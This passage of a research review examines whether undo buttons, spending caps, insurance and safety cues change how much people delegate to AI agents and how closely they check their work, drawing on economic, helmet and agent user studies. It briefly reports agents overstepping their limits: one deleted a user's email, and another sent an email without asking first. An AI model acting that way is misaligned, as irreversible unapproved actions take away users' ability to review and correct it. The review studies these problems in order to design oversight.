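| Dietvorst and colleagues, second experiment | Own forecasts | 47% | 68–71% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | Own forecasts | 44% | 69% |
| Sele and Chugunova | Another person's estimate | 66% | 73% |

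Most people in the last experiment preferred the algorithm even when they could not adjust it. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments since 2020, Irlenbusch (2026) also finds that the evidence challenges simple accounts of algorithm aversion.

The studies differ on accuracy too. Allowing adjustments improved results in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues because fewer people relied on their own forecasts, which were much worse. Sele and Chugunova removed that benefit by making both sources equally good. With only the adjustments affecting accuracy, the average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. A safety net that people use badly can therefore still improve results overall if it leads enough of them to delegate to an agent that performs better than they do.

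Participants also did not focus their corrections on the estimates that most needed them. They adjusted 60% of the estimates with large errors and 64% of the others, and made smaller changes to those with large errors. They had only the information the algorithm had used, and nobody told them how accurate earlier predictions had been, so even vigilant participants may not have been able to tell which students would do unexpectedly well or badly. A user checking an agent's deletions has more information, because they can open the messages.

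A registered trial extends this work to choices that an AI system makes for someone. *AI, Complexity, and Explanations* (Andor, 2026) describes a plan to recruit 9,000 people in the United States, Spain and Germany. Either another person or an AI system picks which lottery a participant will play, and the participant then sees the pick and decides whether to overrule it. The trial also measures how much money people would need to accept the choice or give it up.

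The registry lists January 2026 as the end of the intervention, but no results appear to be public as of December 2026. The trial varies how complicated the lotteries are, who chooses and whether the AI explains its choices. Since every participant can overrule the choice, the trial will show when people use an override, but not whether having one makes them delegate more.

### Delegating actions of differing risk

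Two studies from 2026 observed people using agents on tasks that differed in how easy it was to reverse a mistake. Neither study varied reversibility while keeping the task the same.

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's email. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

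| Task | Stakes | Labelled reversible | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | Yes | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | No | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Moderate | Yes | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | Low | Yes | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | High | No | 3.80 | 2.40 |

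The students wanted to be asked first significantly more in the email task than in any other, and all 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the message without asking. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning discomfort at an action the user would not have authorized, even if the agent did it well. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but had still expected it to pause for review.

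The ratings do not show that irreversibility caused the reaction. The assignment task was also labeled "irreversible", but it produced the weakest wish to be asked. In that task the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check it before submitting anything. The email task differed in several ways at once: the agent acted, the message went to someone else, and nobody could recall it. Students also rated the email task's success at 3.70, against at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so some of the lost trust may reflect the quality of the email. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate reversibility from visibility to others, and that every student did the tasks in the same order.

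The students had to use the agent for every task, so the study measured their attitudes to delegation rather than which tasks they would choose to delegate. People who want a confirmation gate also do not necessarily use it well, as the approval rates in Yan's experiment showed.

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, gave 73 undergraduates 16 tasks on a website for managing posts and user accounts. One group worked by hand, a second could work by hand or use an AI assistant, and a third was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The researchers expected people to use the assistant less for riskier operations, such as deleting records.

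They did not find this pattern. In the two groups with an assistant, participants sent it an average of 0.39 messages per reading task, 0.39 per deleting task, 0.35 per creating task and 0.25 per updating task. These differences were not statistically significant. About half the variation in how much participants used the assistant came from differences between people, so an experiment comparing separate groups with and without undo would need many participants to detect a modest effect.

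The result is weak evidence that people ignore risk. A message count does not show whether a request was careless or asked the assistant to confirm which record it would delete, and Dizon and colleagues call the finding inconclusive. The records also belonged to a website built for the study, so participants had little reason to fear losing one.

### When undo fails

Users can be wrong to believe they can undo an action, even if the software has a working undo command. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The system must have a full record of that state, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change.

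The researchers then tested several ways of reversing an agent's actions. Restoring a saved copy of a file worked when nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. When someone had, restoring the copy erased the later changes in all eight tests. A more selective method removed only the agent's edit if the later changes were in a different paragraph. If the agent's edit and the later changes affected the same line, this method left the file as it was for a person to sort out.

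In another test, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added afterwards. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a recovery check that looked only for that would have passed despite the lost row. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved plain text in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not Safari. It did not recover unsaved formatted text in any of them.

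These cases show that undo can become less valuable over time. A user who trusts the button and keeps working on a file for a week has more to lose by pressing it than one who checks straight away. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often undo fails in ordinary use.

### Automatic rollback and the missing experiment

Some systems reverse failed actions without waiting for the user. Bhatia and Neuman worry that easy reversal in such systems will lead developers to let agents guess more often. An agent estimates whether an action matches what the user wants, and asks if its confidence is below a threshold. Developers can reduce interruptions by lowering the threshold, which makes the agent guess more often.

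Suppose an interruption costs $1 and a wrong action costs $20. The agent should then act without asking only when it is more than 95% confident. If rollback cuts the cost of a mistake to $2, the threshold falls to 50%, which is efficient if $2 is the whole cost. But if the user also loses $3 in time and trouble that the developer does not count, the threshold should be 80%, and an agent set to 50% will act without asking too often.

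Bhatia and Neuman propose permanently recording every rollback against the agent that caused it, much as aviation safety programmes log near misses. They have no data on the effect, and an experiment with users could not test it directly, because the predicted change is in how developers set the threshold.

No published experiment appears to have randomly let some people undo an AI agent's actions and measured what they delegate or how closely they check its work. The return-policy research suggests that people would delegate more if they could undo, and the forecasting experiments suggest that even slight control might be enough to increase delegation. Neither measures whether people check an agent's work less when they can reverse it.

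*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes a design that comes close to providing the measurements such an experiment would need. People could do part of a task themselves, hand it to the AI, or inspect the AI's contribution and take back control. The software would record each of these decisions and occasionally ask people about trust, so researchers could see where ratings and behaviour differ. To test undo, researchers would still have to give it to some participants and withhold it from others.

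## Caps, insurance and limited losses

A cap limits the damage from a mistake even if nobody notices it, whereas undo helps only if the user notices. If an agent that orders office supplies can spend at most $20, a bad order cannot cost more than that.

For the user, a $20 cap resembles insurance with a $20 deductible, which is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. If an insured loss is $100, the policyholder pays $20 and the insurer pays $80. With the cap, the user pays $20 and nobody spends the other $80. Under limited liability, the agent can lose more than $20, but a bank, an employer or a software company pays the excess. In each case the user can lose no more than $20, and economists have tested how people behave in that position.

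### Why cover should reduce care

Economists distinguish self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. When an automated agent does the shopping, reading an order before the agent places it is self-protection, and choosing a shop that accepts returns is self-insurance.

Suppose a user puts e dollars' worth of effort into self-protection, an error then has probability p(e), and the user pays D if it happens. Then

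expected cost = e + p(e)D

and at the best level of effort, −p′(e)D = 1

where −p′(e) is the fall in probability from one more dollar of effort. The user should continue until the last dollar of effort saves exactly one dollar. If each dollar of effort achieves less than the one before, a smaller D means stopping sooner. With full cover, D is zero and effort saves the user nothing. A deductible makes D positive, so some effort becomes worthwhile again. Pannequin, Corcos and Montmarquette (2016), in *Behavioral foundations of the substitutability between insurance and self-insurance*, note that partial cover can therefore induce care even when the insurer cannot see how careful the policyholder is.

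Insurance's effect on self-insurance depends on how the policy pays out. Suppose a precaution would reduce a $100 loss to $60. If the user pays 20% of any loss, the precaution saves them $8. If they pay the first $20, it saves them nothing. If the insurer pays a fixed sum agreed in advance, it saves them the full $40. Pannequin and colleagues model the fixed sum, and in their theory people do not self-insure less when the insurer cannot observe their behaviour. Insurance and self-insurance can still substitute for each other. In their experiment, people could combine the two under six price schemes, and they bought more self-insurance when each unit of insurance cost more. They changed their choices less than the theory predicted and kept their total protection fairly steady.

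None of this requires people to aim for a constant level of risk, though some accounts assume that they do. *Moral hazard in the insurance industry* (van Wolferen, Inbar and Zeelenberg, 2013) gives the example of Jeff, who has a 5% chance of needing a €100 visit to the doctor, an expected cost of €5. Insurance that pays 90% cuts his own expected cost to €0.50. Jeff then stops taking his vitamin pills, which raises the chance to 50% and brings his expected cost back to €5. The total expected cost, including the insurer's share, is now €50. Someone who weighed the cost of the pills against the savings might also stop taking them, but would have no reason to seek new risks until their expected cost was back to €5.

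### Does the amount of cover matter?

The theory predicts that people who bear more of a loss will make more effort to avoid it. *The Impact of Introducing Co-insurance into an Insurance Policy on Moral Hazard* (Forlicz and Forlicz, 2022) tested this in three experiments with students in Wrocław. Students had up to an hour to learn 50 words, and the time they spent studying was the measure of effort. They lost one or two course credits for each word they forgot. Most could buy insurance that covered 100%, 90% or 80% of the lost credits, while the rest were not offered insurance.

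| Cover | Minutes of study, first experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 | 33 | 28 |
| 90% | 48 | 34 | not offered |
| 80% | 40 | 34 | 29 |
| None, though willing to buy | 45 | 33 | 34 |

The predicted order appeared only in the third experiment, where the differences in study time were not statistically significant. When Forlicz and Forlicz compared all the insured participants in that experiment with all the uninsured ones, the insured studied about three minutes less, a difference of borderline statistical significance. But some of the uninsured had turned insurance down, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Forlicz and Forlicz conclude that the level of cover is not crucial.

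That conclusion applies only to generous cover. Even the least protected of the insured students bore only 20% of each loss, so the experiments could not show what happens when people bear between 20% and 100%. Only 15 of the 42 students who claimed on their insurance in the first experiment correctly named the policy they had bought. The theory also leaves out the form that students had to hand in to be compensated, which gave them a reason to avoid losses.

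Still, fully insured students could have skipped the work altogether, but only two did across all three experiments. Forlicz and Forlicz suggest the others may have distrusted the offer, misunderstood it or felt embarrassed to write nothing.

Mol, Botzen and Blasch (2020), in *Risk reduction in compulsory disaster insurance*, measured self-insurance instead, with money at stake. Their 357 participants, mostly students in Amsterdam, each owned a virtual house that might flood in any of 12 rounds. A flood cost up to 50,000 units of game money, and participants could pay for measures that reduced the damage in every later round. The computer randomly assigned them either no insurance or compulsory insurance that left them paying 5%, 15% or 20% of the damage. (Mol and colleagues call this share a deductible, although the word usually means a fixed sum.) Participants played several such games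 and received the result of one, worth up to €7. One randomly drawn participant played for a hundred times as much.

The third column below shows how much a participant who took no measures could expect to pay over the 12 rounds. This is the chance of a flood multiplied by the participant's share of the damage and by 12.

| Chance of flood per round | Participant's share | Expected payments without measures | Average spent on measures in the first round |
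|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% (no insurance) | 18,000 | 2,712 |
| 3% | 20% | 3,600 | 2,727 |
| 3% | 15% | 2,700 | 2,405 |
| 3% | 5% | 900 | 1,793 |
| 15% | 100% (no insurance) | 90,000 | 7,288 |
| 15% | 20% | 18,000 | 5,421 |
| 15% | 15% | 13,500 | 4,050 |
| 15% | 5% | 4,500 | 3,471 |

When floods were common, insured people spent significantly less on protection than uninsured people at every level of cover, though they spent more when they had to pay a larger share of the damage themselves, as the theory predicts. When floods were rare, insurance made a difference only for those who paid just 5% of the damage. Mol and colleagues conclude that moral hazard is less of a problem where losses are unlikely.

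The table suggests a less comforting reason for that result. Uninsured people facing rare floods spent only 2,712 on precautions against an expected loss of 18,000, so insurance could not reduce their spending by much. People who paid 5% of the damage from rare floods spent about twice their expected loss. Cutting the amount at stake by 95% reduced spending by only a third.

Participants also seem to have responded more to the frequency of floods than to their cost. Two groups in the table had the same expected payment of 18,000, but the group facing frequent floods at a fifth of the full cost spent twice as much on protection as the group facing rare floods at full cost.

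Rewarding care directly had a larger effect than making people pay more of the loss. In another group, the insurer reduced the premium for anyone who took protective measures. When floods were frequent and people paid 5% of the loss, the discount raised average first-round spending on protection from 3,471 to 8,967, more than the uninsured spent.

### Risk that pays

In those two studies, taking less care saved only effort or the cost of a precaution. People who delegate a riskier task to an agent also hope to gain from it. Zhang and Palma (2018), in *Compulsory versus Voluntary Insurance*, studied risk-taking for gain with a balloon task, in which each pump earns a cent but a burst balloon earns nothing. Their 299 online participants chose a number of pumps for each of 30 balloons. Insurance was available only for the first and last balloons. It cost 40 cents and paid 64 cents if the balloon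 burst.

Without insurance, the expected earnings from k pumps are k(128 − k)/128 cents, which are highest at 64 pumps. The chance of a burst is k/128, so insurance that pays 64 cents after a burst adds 64k/128 cents to the expected earnings. This raises the best choice to 96 pumps and the chance of a burst from 50% to 75%.

One group could choose whether to buy insurance, a second had to have it, and a third had to take half the cover and could buy the other half. By the same calculation, half the cover should raise the best number of pumps by 16. Zhang and Palma compared the insured balloons with the 28 uninsured ones that came between them.

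| Insurance | Predicted extra pumps | First balloon | Last balloon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, bought | 32 | 33.7 | 40.8 |
| Compulsory | 32 | 15.4 | 39.8 |
| Half compulsory, bought the rest | 32 | 23.2 | 35.2 |
| Half compulsory, declined the rest | 16 | 2.9 | 16.9 |

By the last balloon, people were responding at least as strongly as the theory predicts. People in the voluntary group who declined insurance showed no significant change between these balloons and the rest, so the increase was probably not just a final gamble. Responding is easy in this task, since a participant only has to type a higher number and can see what it might earn.

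Zhang and Palma suggest that people who turned down the second half of the cover thought of themselves as uninsured. That may explain their response to the first balloon, but their response to the last one was about right for people with half the cover.

People with compulsory insurance responded to it much less on the first balloon than on the last. Zhang and Palma think some of them ignored insurance they had not had to decide about. Users might likewise overlook a cap that came with the software until they have used the agent for a while.

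The extra risk raised participants' earnings but cost the insurer more than they gained. On the last balloon, people with compulsory insurance earned 24 cents on average, while the insurer lost 11 cents.

### When others pay

People may take less risk out of concern for whoever pays for the losses. In Füllbrunn and Neugebauer's *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking*, 112 students in Magdeburg received 150 cents each round and could lose 100 of them. They could spend up to 50 cents to avoid the loss, and each cent cut its probability by two percentage points.

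Students spent 88% of the 50-cent maximum when they bore their own losses and 57% in the safety-net game, where groups of four shared every loss equally. The theory predicts a larger fall, from 100% to zero. A student who bore the whole loss saved two cents on average for every cent spent, so the best choice was to spend all 50. When the group shared the loss, each cent saved the spender only half a cent, so a selfish player would spend nothing.

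The response was less than a third of the predicted size, but sharing still more than tripled the number of losses. The average probability of a loss is 12% when people spend 88% of the maximum and 43% when they spend 57%.

Restraint also weakened over the ten rounds. The share of students who spent nothing rose from 10% in the first round of the safety-net game to about 30% in the last, while spending did not fall among those who bore their own losses. Students tended to spend more after their own losses and less after losses by the others in their group. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer interpret the first reaction as a sense of responsibility and the second as cooperation that depends on what others do. They compare the gradual change with Grossman's study of American savings institutions, in which newly insured institutions at first took less risk than uninsured ones and took more only after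 about five years.

Neither reaction fully applies to a cap on an agent's spending, because nobody else pays for the user's mistakes. The user has no one to feel responsible towards and no careless group members to imitate. The experiment is a better guide to limited liability, such as when an employer pays for the mistakes of an employee's agent.

### Choosing cover and having it

Outside the laboratory, people with insurance have usually chosen it, often because they expect to need it. Economists call this adverse selection. If insured drivers have more accidents, insurance may have made them careless, or bad drivers may have bought more of it. Comparing users who set low caps with users who set none would have the same problem.

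Guber, Kocher and Winter (*Does having insurance change individuals' self-confidence?*, 2021) separated the two effects by asking people whether they wanted insurance and then assigning it partly by chance. Their 167 participants in Munich forecast the price of an invented stock from two clues. Each started with 100 points, worth €10, and lost one point for every point of error in a randomly chosen round. After some practice, they chose whether to pay 22.5 points for insurance that covered 65% of the loss. The computer followed each choice with 70% probability and otherwise did the opposite.

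Of the 109 people who wanted insurance, 41 had to go without, and 13 of the 58 who did not want it had to pay for it. The effect of insurance can therefore be measured by comparing insured and uninsured people who made the same choice, and differences in who chooses insurance by comparing people who had the same cover but made different choices. The 70% chance of getting one's choice is a compromise, because a higher chance would give people more reason to choose honestly but leave fewer of them with the opposite of what they chose.

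Having insurance increased the average error by 4.1 points, and people who had wanted insurance made errors 4.0 points larger than those who had not. Simply comparing people who bought insurance with people who declined it would have combined these differences into one of about eight points, twice the real effect of being insured.

Participants also guessed how they ranked among the 23 or 24 people in their session. Insurance lowered their true rank by 2.3 places but did not significantly change the rank they guessed. People who had wanted insurance correctly placed themselves lower. Participants seem to have known how good they were at the task but not how insurance affected their performance. Guber and colleagues suggest that people fail to anticipate their own moral hazard, or that insurance makes the task feel easier. Asking users whether a cap has made them less careful may therefore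 reveal little.

The group of 13 is too small to show whether unwanted insurance works differently from wanted insurance. The study also kept earnings from falling below zero, so even people without insurance could lose at most 100 points.

Even with random assignment, comparing insured and uninsured people can also mislead, because telling people they are uninsured can itself make them more careful. In *The Psychology of Insurance*, van Wolferen (2014) told some people that they were insured, told others that they were not, and did not mention insurance to a third group. In two imagined situations, one of them a skiing trip, those told that they were uninsured were less willing to take risks than both other groups. The same thing happened in a third study, where everyone played an identical gamble for money and only the label differed. People told that they were insured were not noticeably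 bolder than those who heard nothing about insurance.

If an experiment compares "your agent has a $20 cap" with "your agent has no cap", the second message may work as a warning. A third group that hears nothing about caps would show which message changed behaviour. The labelled gamble shows that people can respond to the mention of insurance even when their possible gains and losses stay the same.

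### Care that is hard to keep up

Evidence of ex ante moral hazard is weaker for real insurance than the balloon task might suggest. Van Wolferen and colleagues reviewed studies of health insurance and found effects mainly on precautions that take continuing effort.

The clearest example comes from a part of Ghana where malaria is common. After insurance for malaria treatment became available, people made less use of mosquito nets that they had to keep treating with insecticide, but their use of factory-treated nets, which needed no re-treatment, did not fall. In the United States, when states required basic health insurance to cover diabetes treatment, the average body mass index of people with diabetes rose by 6%, while that of other people did not change. Avoiding sugar takes daily effort, and the insurance now covered some of the medical costs of giving up.

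Insurance can also encourage care. Van Wolferen and colleagues describe a study of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for Americans over 65. After adjusting for contact with doctors, the researchers found that men who had never had insurance before became almost 40% less likely to exercise once they joined. But the men also saw doctors more often, and the doctors' influence cancelled out this effect. The study used existing records, and men who reach 65 without ever having had insurance may differ from others in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

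### What this suggests for agent budgets

None of these experiments gave people an agent, so they support only predictions about caps. In the inbox example from the first section, an error has a probability of 0.1, and a $2 check catches 70% of errors. The check is worth its cost only if an error would cost the user more than about $29. With a cap of $30, a sensible user checks, and the expected harm is $0.90. With a cap of $28, the user stops checking, and the expected harm rises to $2.80. The cap would have to fall to $9 to bring the expected harm back down to $0.90. Tightening a cap slightly can therefore increase expected harm, and an experiment that compared only "cap" with "no cap" would not detect this.

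Real users will probably respond less strongly to a cap when deciding how closely to check an agent's work. The students in Wrocław kept studying when they had nothing to lose, and the forecasters in Munich became only somewhat less accurate. People responded much more strongly in the balloon task, where taking more risk brought extra money and required no effort. This suggests that a cap may affect which tasks people delegate more than how closely they check the work, although the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

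If the evidence from health insurance carries over, a cap will mostly reduce checks that users repeat, such as reading every order before the agent places it. It should have less effect on precautions that they set up once, such as automatic backups.

The agent's reliability may matter as much as the size of the cap. People in the flood experiment did little about rare losses even when they had no insurance. If users treat a reliable agent the same way, they will check it little with or without a cap, so the cap will bring nearly its full benefit. Users have more reason to check an agent that makes frequent mistakes, so a cap could reduce their checking more.

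Caps also differ from insurance in ways that the experiments do not cover. A limit of $20 per purchase blocks a useful $35 purchase as well as a harmful one, so users have a reason to raise it. It also still allows a loss of $200 if the agent makes ten bad purchases. A limit on the number of actions may not limit the loss at all, because an agent that can delete only fifty messages a day can still delete an important one.

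The flood experiment's premium discount suggests that a developer could raise the budget cap for users who review the agent's past purchases, instead of lowering it so that careless users lose less. The review would have to require actual reading, though, because a user who only wanted a bigger budget could otherwise click through the list.

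## Bicycle helmets and the feeling of protection

In the insurance experiments, the insurance covered the losses participants were trying to avoid. Gamble and Walker tested the stronger claim that a safety cue makes people take more risks even when it gives them no protection. If they are right, an undo button for deleted mail could make a user bolder about sending email, which the button cannot reverse.

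The model in the first section predicts no such effect, because its users respond to the share of a loss they believe they will recover, and nobody expects a helmet to recover losses in a computer game. Gamble and Walker propose priming instead. They suggest that wearing something associated with safety brings related ideas to mind without the wearer noticing, and that those ideas influence what the wearer does next.

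### The balloon task

Gamble and Walker measured risk-taking with the balloon task. Zhang and Palma's insurance experiment used a version in which players chose the number of pumps in advance, but in the usual version they pump one step at a time:

1. A balloon appears on the screen. The computer has secretly picked a bursting point between 1 and 128 pumps.
2. Each press of a button inflates the balloon and adds a fixed sum to the player's winnings.
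3. The player can stop at any time and bank the winnings.
4. If the balloon bursts first, the player loses the winnings from that balloon. Either way, a new balloon appears.

The score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst, because a burst balloon does not show how many pumps the player intended.

Average earnings are highest at 64 pumps, as in Zhang and Palma's version without insurance, so up to that point players who take more risk earn more on average. Players don't know the odds, so a low score may reflect caution or a wrong guess about when balloons burst.

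### A helmet in a computer game

Gamble and Walker told 80 unpaid participants that a device would track their gaze while they completed "computer-based risk-taking measures". The tracker came with two standard mounts, a bicycle helmet and a baseball cap, and each participant wore one, chosen at random. The device tracked nothing, because the experimenters had removed its mirror, but they ran a fake calibration to make the story convincing. Participants then filled in a questionnaire about how much they seek thrills and new experiences, and played 30 rounds of a balloon game for imaginary money.

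| | Helmet | Cap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 39 | 41 | |
| Average pumps | 40.4 | 31.1 | 0.59 |
| Sensation-seeking score, out of 40 | 23.2 | 18.8 | 0.73 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Both differences were statistically significant. Anxiety did not differ between the groups, and people's scores on the balloon task were unrelated to how often they cycled or wore a helmet.

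The helmet wearers' extra risk raised their expected earnings. At one cent per pump, someone who always stops at 31 pumps bursts 24% of balloons and earns about 23.5 cents per balloon, while someone who stops at 40 bursts about 31% and earns 27.5 cents.

The questionnaire result is harder to explain. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, point out that sensation seeking is a stable personality trait, which a few minutes in a helmet should not change. Participants answered the questionnaire only after putting on the headgear. If the helmet group included more thrill-seekers from the start, that could explain both differences. Random assignment would rarely produce such a large gap by chance, but asking the questions beforehand would have shown whether it had.

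### The experimenters' expectations

Radun and Lajunen (2018), in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, doubt that the helmet caused the difference. The experimenters knew the hypothesis and fitted the helmet themselves, so they knew who was wearing it and could have unintentionally conveyed their expectations to participants. Radun and Lajunen cite evidence that such expectations can produce effects as large as d = 1 in some kinds of experiment, which is larger than either difference here.

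Participants may also have guessed the study's purpose. The instructions had already mentioned risk-taking, and a helmet would have been another hint to anyone who knew of Walker's widely reported earlier research on helmets. Gamble and Walker did not report how they recruited people, but if the participants were students at the researchers' university, some may have known of that work.

Radun and Lajunen also ask why Gamble and Walker planned for a large effect. Gamble and Walker's sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.63, although Hedlund's rule, that people do not compensate for protection they don't know about, implied no effect. The only reason they gave was that they "hoped to see relatively substantial effects". Only a large difference can reach statistical significance in a small sample, so a significant result probably overstates the true effect.

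None of this shows that the experimenters influenced anyone, and Radun and Lajunen accept that nobody can now find out. Gamble and Walker do not appear to have published a reply.

### A second helmet experiment

Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to replicate and extend the result using real money. Their 40 participants, half of whom wore helmets, each made 240 choices between two gambles. One gamble always paid either 11 cents or nothing, with equal probability. The other varied between trials, from a gamble that paid 10 cents or 1 cent to one that paid 6 cents or 5 cents. Every gamble was worth 5.5 cents on average, and participants won about €13 each.

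Schmidt and colleagues expected helmet wearers to take more risks and to show less frontal midline theta, a brain rhythm of four to eight cycles per second that electrodes pick up near the front of the scalp. Researchers treat it as a sign of cognitive control, the ability to keep one's behaviour in line with one's goals.

The helmet group did not make riskier choices overall, and sensation-seeking scores were almost the same in the two groups (22.5 with the helmet and 22.1 without). Theta was lower in the helmet group (p = 0.04), but people with lower theta did not choose the risky gamble more often, so the recordings do not support the idea that weaker control led to risk-taking.

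This is a weak test of the original claim. With 20 people per group, a study has about a 45% chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.59 and about a 15% chance of detecting one of d = 0.3.

The task had also changed. In the balloon task, extra risk raises average earnings up to a point and participants don't know the odds, whereas these gambles had known odds and the same average payment. A prime may affect one task but not another. *Pro Free Will Priming Enhances “Risk-Taking” Behavior in the Iowa Gambling Task* describes two studies in which statements supporting free will affected choices in a card game but not in the balloon task.

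Everyone wore a cap of electrodes, but only the helmet group also wore a shower cap and a helmet on top of it. Discomfort could have affected their choices or the recordings, and one participant said that the helmet restricted her movements. Schmidt and colleagues improved the reporting of recruitment and asked participants about their suspicions. However, Radun and Lajunen's main objection still applies because only the participants were blind to the comparison.

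Schmidt and colleagues conclude that helmets cause "risk indifference". Helmet wearers chose the risky gamble about half the time regardless of the alternative, while the control group chose it less often when the alternative was safer. With the safest alternative, helmet wearers chose the gamble 49% of the time and the control group 26%.

Schmidt and colleagues had predicted a general preference for risk and arrived at this interpretation only after seeing the data. People pressing buttons at random would also choose the risky gamble half the time. Schmidt and colleagues reject that explanation because helmet wearers rated the safest gamble less favourably than the control group did. But participants rated six gambles on three scales, and this was the only significant difference between the groups in those 18 comparisons. About one would be expected by chance.

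No preregistered direct replication of Gamble and Walker's experiment appears to have been published as of December 2026. Such a study would use the original headgear and balloon task and fix its analysis in advance. It would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.3.

### Reminders of God

In 2015, Kupor, Laurin and Levav tested a similar claim. They reported nine studies in which reminders of God made people more willing to take risks that did not involve morality, and suggested that the reminders led people to expect divine protection. All nine results were statistically significant.

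*Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* (Gervais et al., 2020) reports preregistered replications of two of the studies, with 1,104 people in total. Neither replication found the effect. The combined data from the replications and the two original studies were about 11 times as likely if there was no effect as under the alternative hypothesis tested. FORRT's *Anticipating Divine Protection?*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists another failed replication from a student project.

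These failures do not disprove Gamble and Walker's claim, because a helmet is a different kind of cue. They do show that a significant result in this field may be weak evidence. Nine significant results supported the claim about God, while the claim about helmets in unrelated tasks rests mainly on one experiment.

### Helmets on real bicycles

Helmets protect cyclists. In the two largest injury meta-analyses covered by *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (Büth, Barbour and Abdel-Aty, 2023), helmet wearers had 60% and 69% lower odds of serious head injury in a crash. A cyclist who knows this has a reason to ride faster with a helmet, so experiments on real bicycles test ordinary risk compensation.

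For *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (2011), Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg had 35 cyclists ride 0.4 km downhill in Oslo, once with a helmet and once without. People who normally wore helmets rode more slowly without one and felt more at risk. People who did not normally wear helmets showed no change in speed or perceived risk. Fyhri and Phillips found the same pattern in 2013 with 27 cyclists, whom they had ride one-handed to increase any difference between the two conditions.

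Phillips and colleagues interpret the first result as compensation, in which regular users feel safer in a helmet and so cycle faster. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in a critique also called *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, object that slowing down without a helmet does not prove that anyone sped up when they began wearing one. Regular users may just feel exposed without their usual protection. Similarly, van Wolferen's insurance studies found that people became more cautious when told they were uninsured, but not bolder when told they were insured.

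Sundfør, Fyhri and colleagues (2016), in *Still no risk compensation for bicycle helmets*, measured the downhill speed of about 40 cyclists who did not normally wear helmets. Each cyclist rode 2.4 km with a helmet and without one. The cyclists then wore helmets on a set route to get used to them, and repeated the test 1.5 to 2 hours after the first. Getting used to the helmet did not make them ride faster. Esmaeilikia and colleagues report figures for 31 of these cyclists, whose speeds with and without a helmet differed by 0.32 km/h in the second test (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 1.5). The experiment makes a large immediate response unlikely, but people could still change their riding over months.

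Children may respond more strongly to protection. Gamble and Walker cite Morrongiello, Walpole and Lassenby (2007), who had children run obstacle courses with and without safety gear and concluded that wearing the gear can increase risk-taking. Since the gear could protect the children if they fell, this too is evidence about ordinary risk compensation, not priming.

Speeds in everyday traffic are harder to interpret, because cyclists choose when to wear a helmet. In Messiah and colleagues' study in Bordeaux, men averaged 19.2 km/h with a helmet and 16.8 km/h without, but they wore one in only 5% of observations. Radun and colleagues suggest that a man might ride slowly to work without a helmet, to avoid arriving sweaty, and put one on for a fast weekend ride. Schleinitz, Petzoldt and Gehlert (2018) recorded the trips of 76 cyclists, who wore helmets more often on longer trips. After accounting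 for trip length and other factors, the researchers found no significant relationship between helmet use and speed.

The systematic review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues covers 23 studies of helmets and risky behaviour. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten, helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists. One of the two supporting studies was Gamble and Walker's. The other, by Walker alone, measured how closely drivers passed a cyclist, so it did not show that cyclists took more risks.

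The count exaggerates the strength of the evidence against compensation. Sixteen of the studies used surveys or crash records, and cautious people may be more likely to wear helmets. Only the three Norwegian experiments measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet. The review classes all three as not supporting compensation, although Phillips and colleagues had interpreted their own results as supporting it. A later survey, which *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* summarizes, found that people who always wore a helmet reported more risky situations than people who did not wear one. That result has the same self-selection problem.

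### Separating the cue from the protection

An experiment on undo can still use a cue that offers no protection, as Gamble and Walker did. Researchers could randomly give participants an agent with or without a working undo button, then show half of each group a shield icon and the other half a neutral one. Comparing the icons would show the effect of the cue, and comparing agents with and without undo would show the effect of real protection. The neutral icon should be as large and noticeable as the shield, as the baseball cap was compared with the helmet in the first helmet experiment.

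To find out whether boldness spreads to unprotected tasks, the researchers could add a task that the undo button does not cover, such as sending an email. They would first need to check that participants know the button cannot recall a sent email. Otherwise, participants might act boldly because they think they are protected, and this would look like evidence for priming.

Software can assign the conditions and give the instructions, so that no experimenter influences the participants. Personality questions should come before participants see the button. The balloon task could also come first, to measure how much risk each person usually takes, though researchers dispute whether laboratory risk tasks predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

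The size of the helmet effect is a poor basis for choosing a sample size. An experiment planned around d = 0.59 needs about 92 people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the true effect of the cue is d = 0.3, an experiment of that size has only about a 30% chance of detecting it, so a null result would be very weak evidence that the cue has no effect.

The downhill experiments also suggest studying people who are new to undo separately from those who are used to it. Someone who loses a familiar undo button may check an agent's work more closely than someone who never had one. An experiment that only takes the button away could therefore overestimate how much adding one reduces checking.

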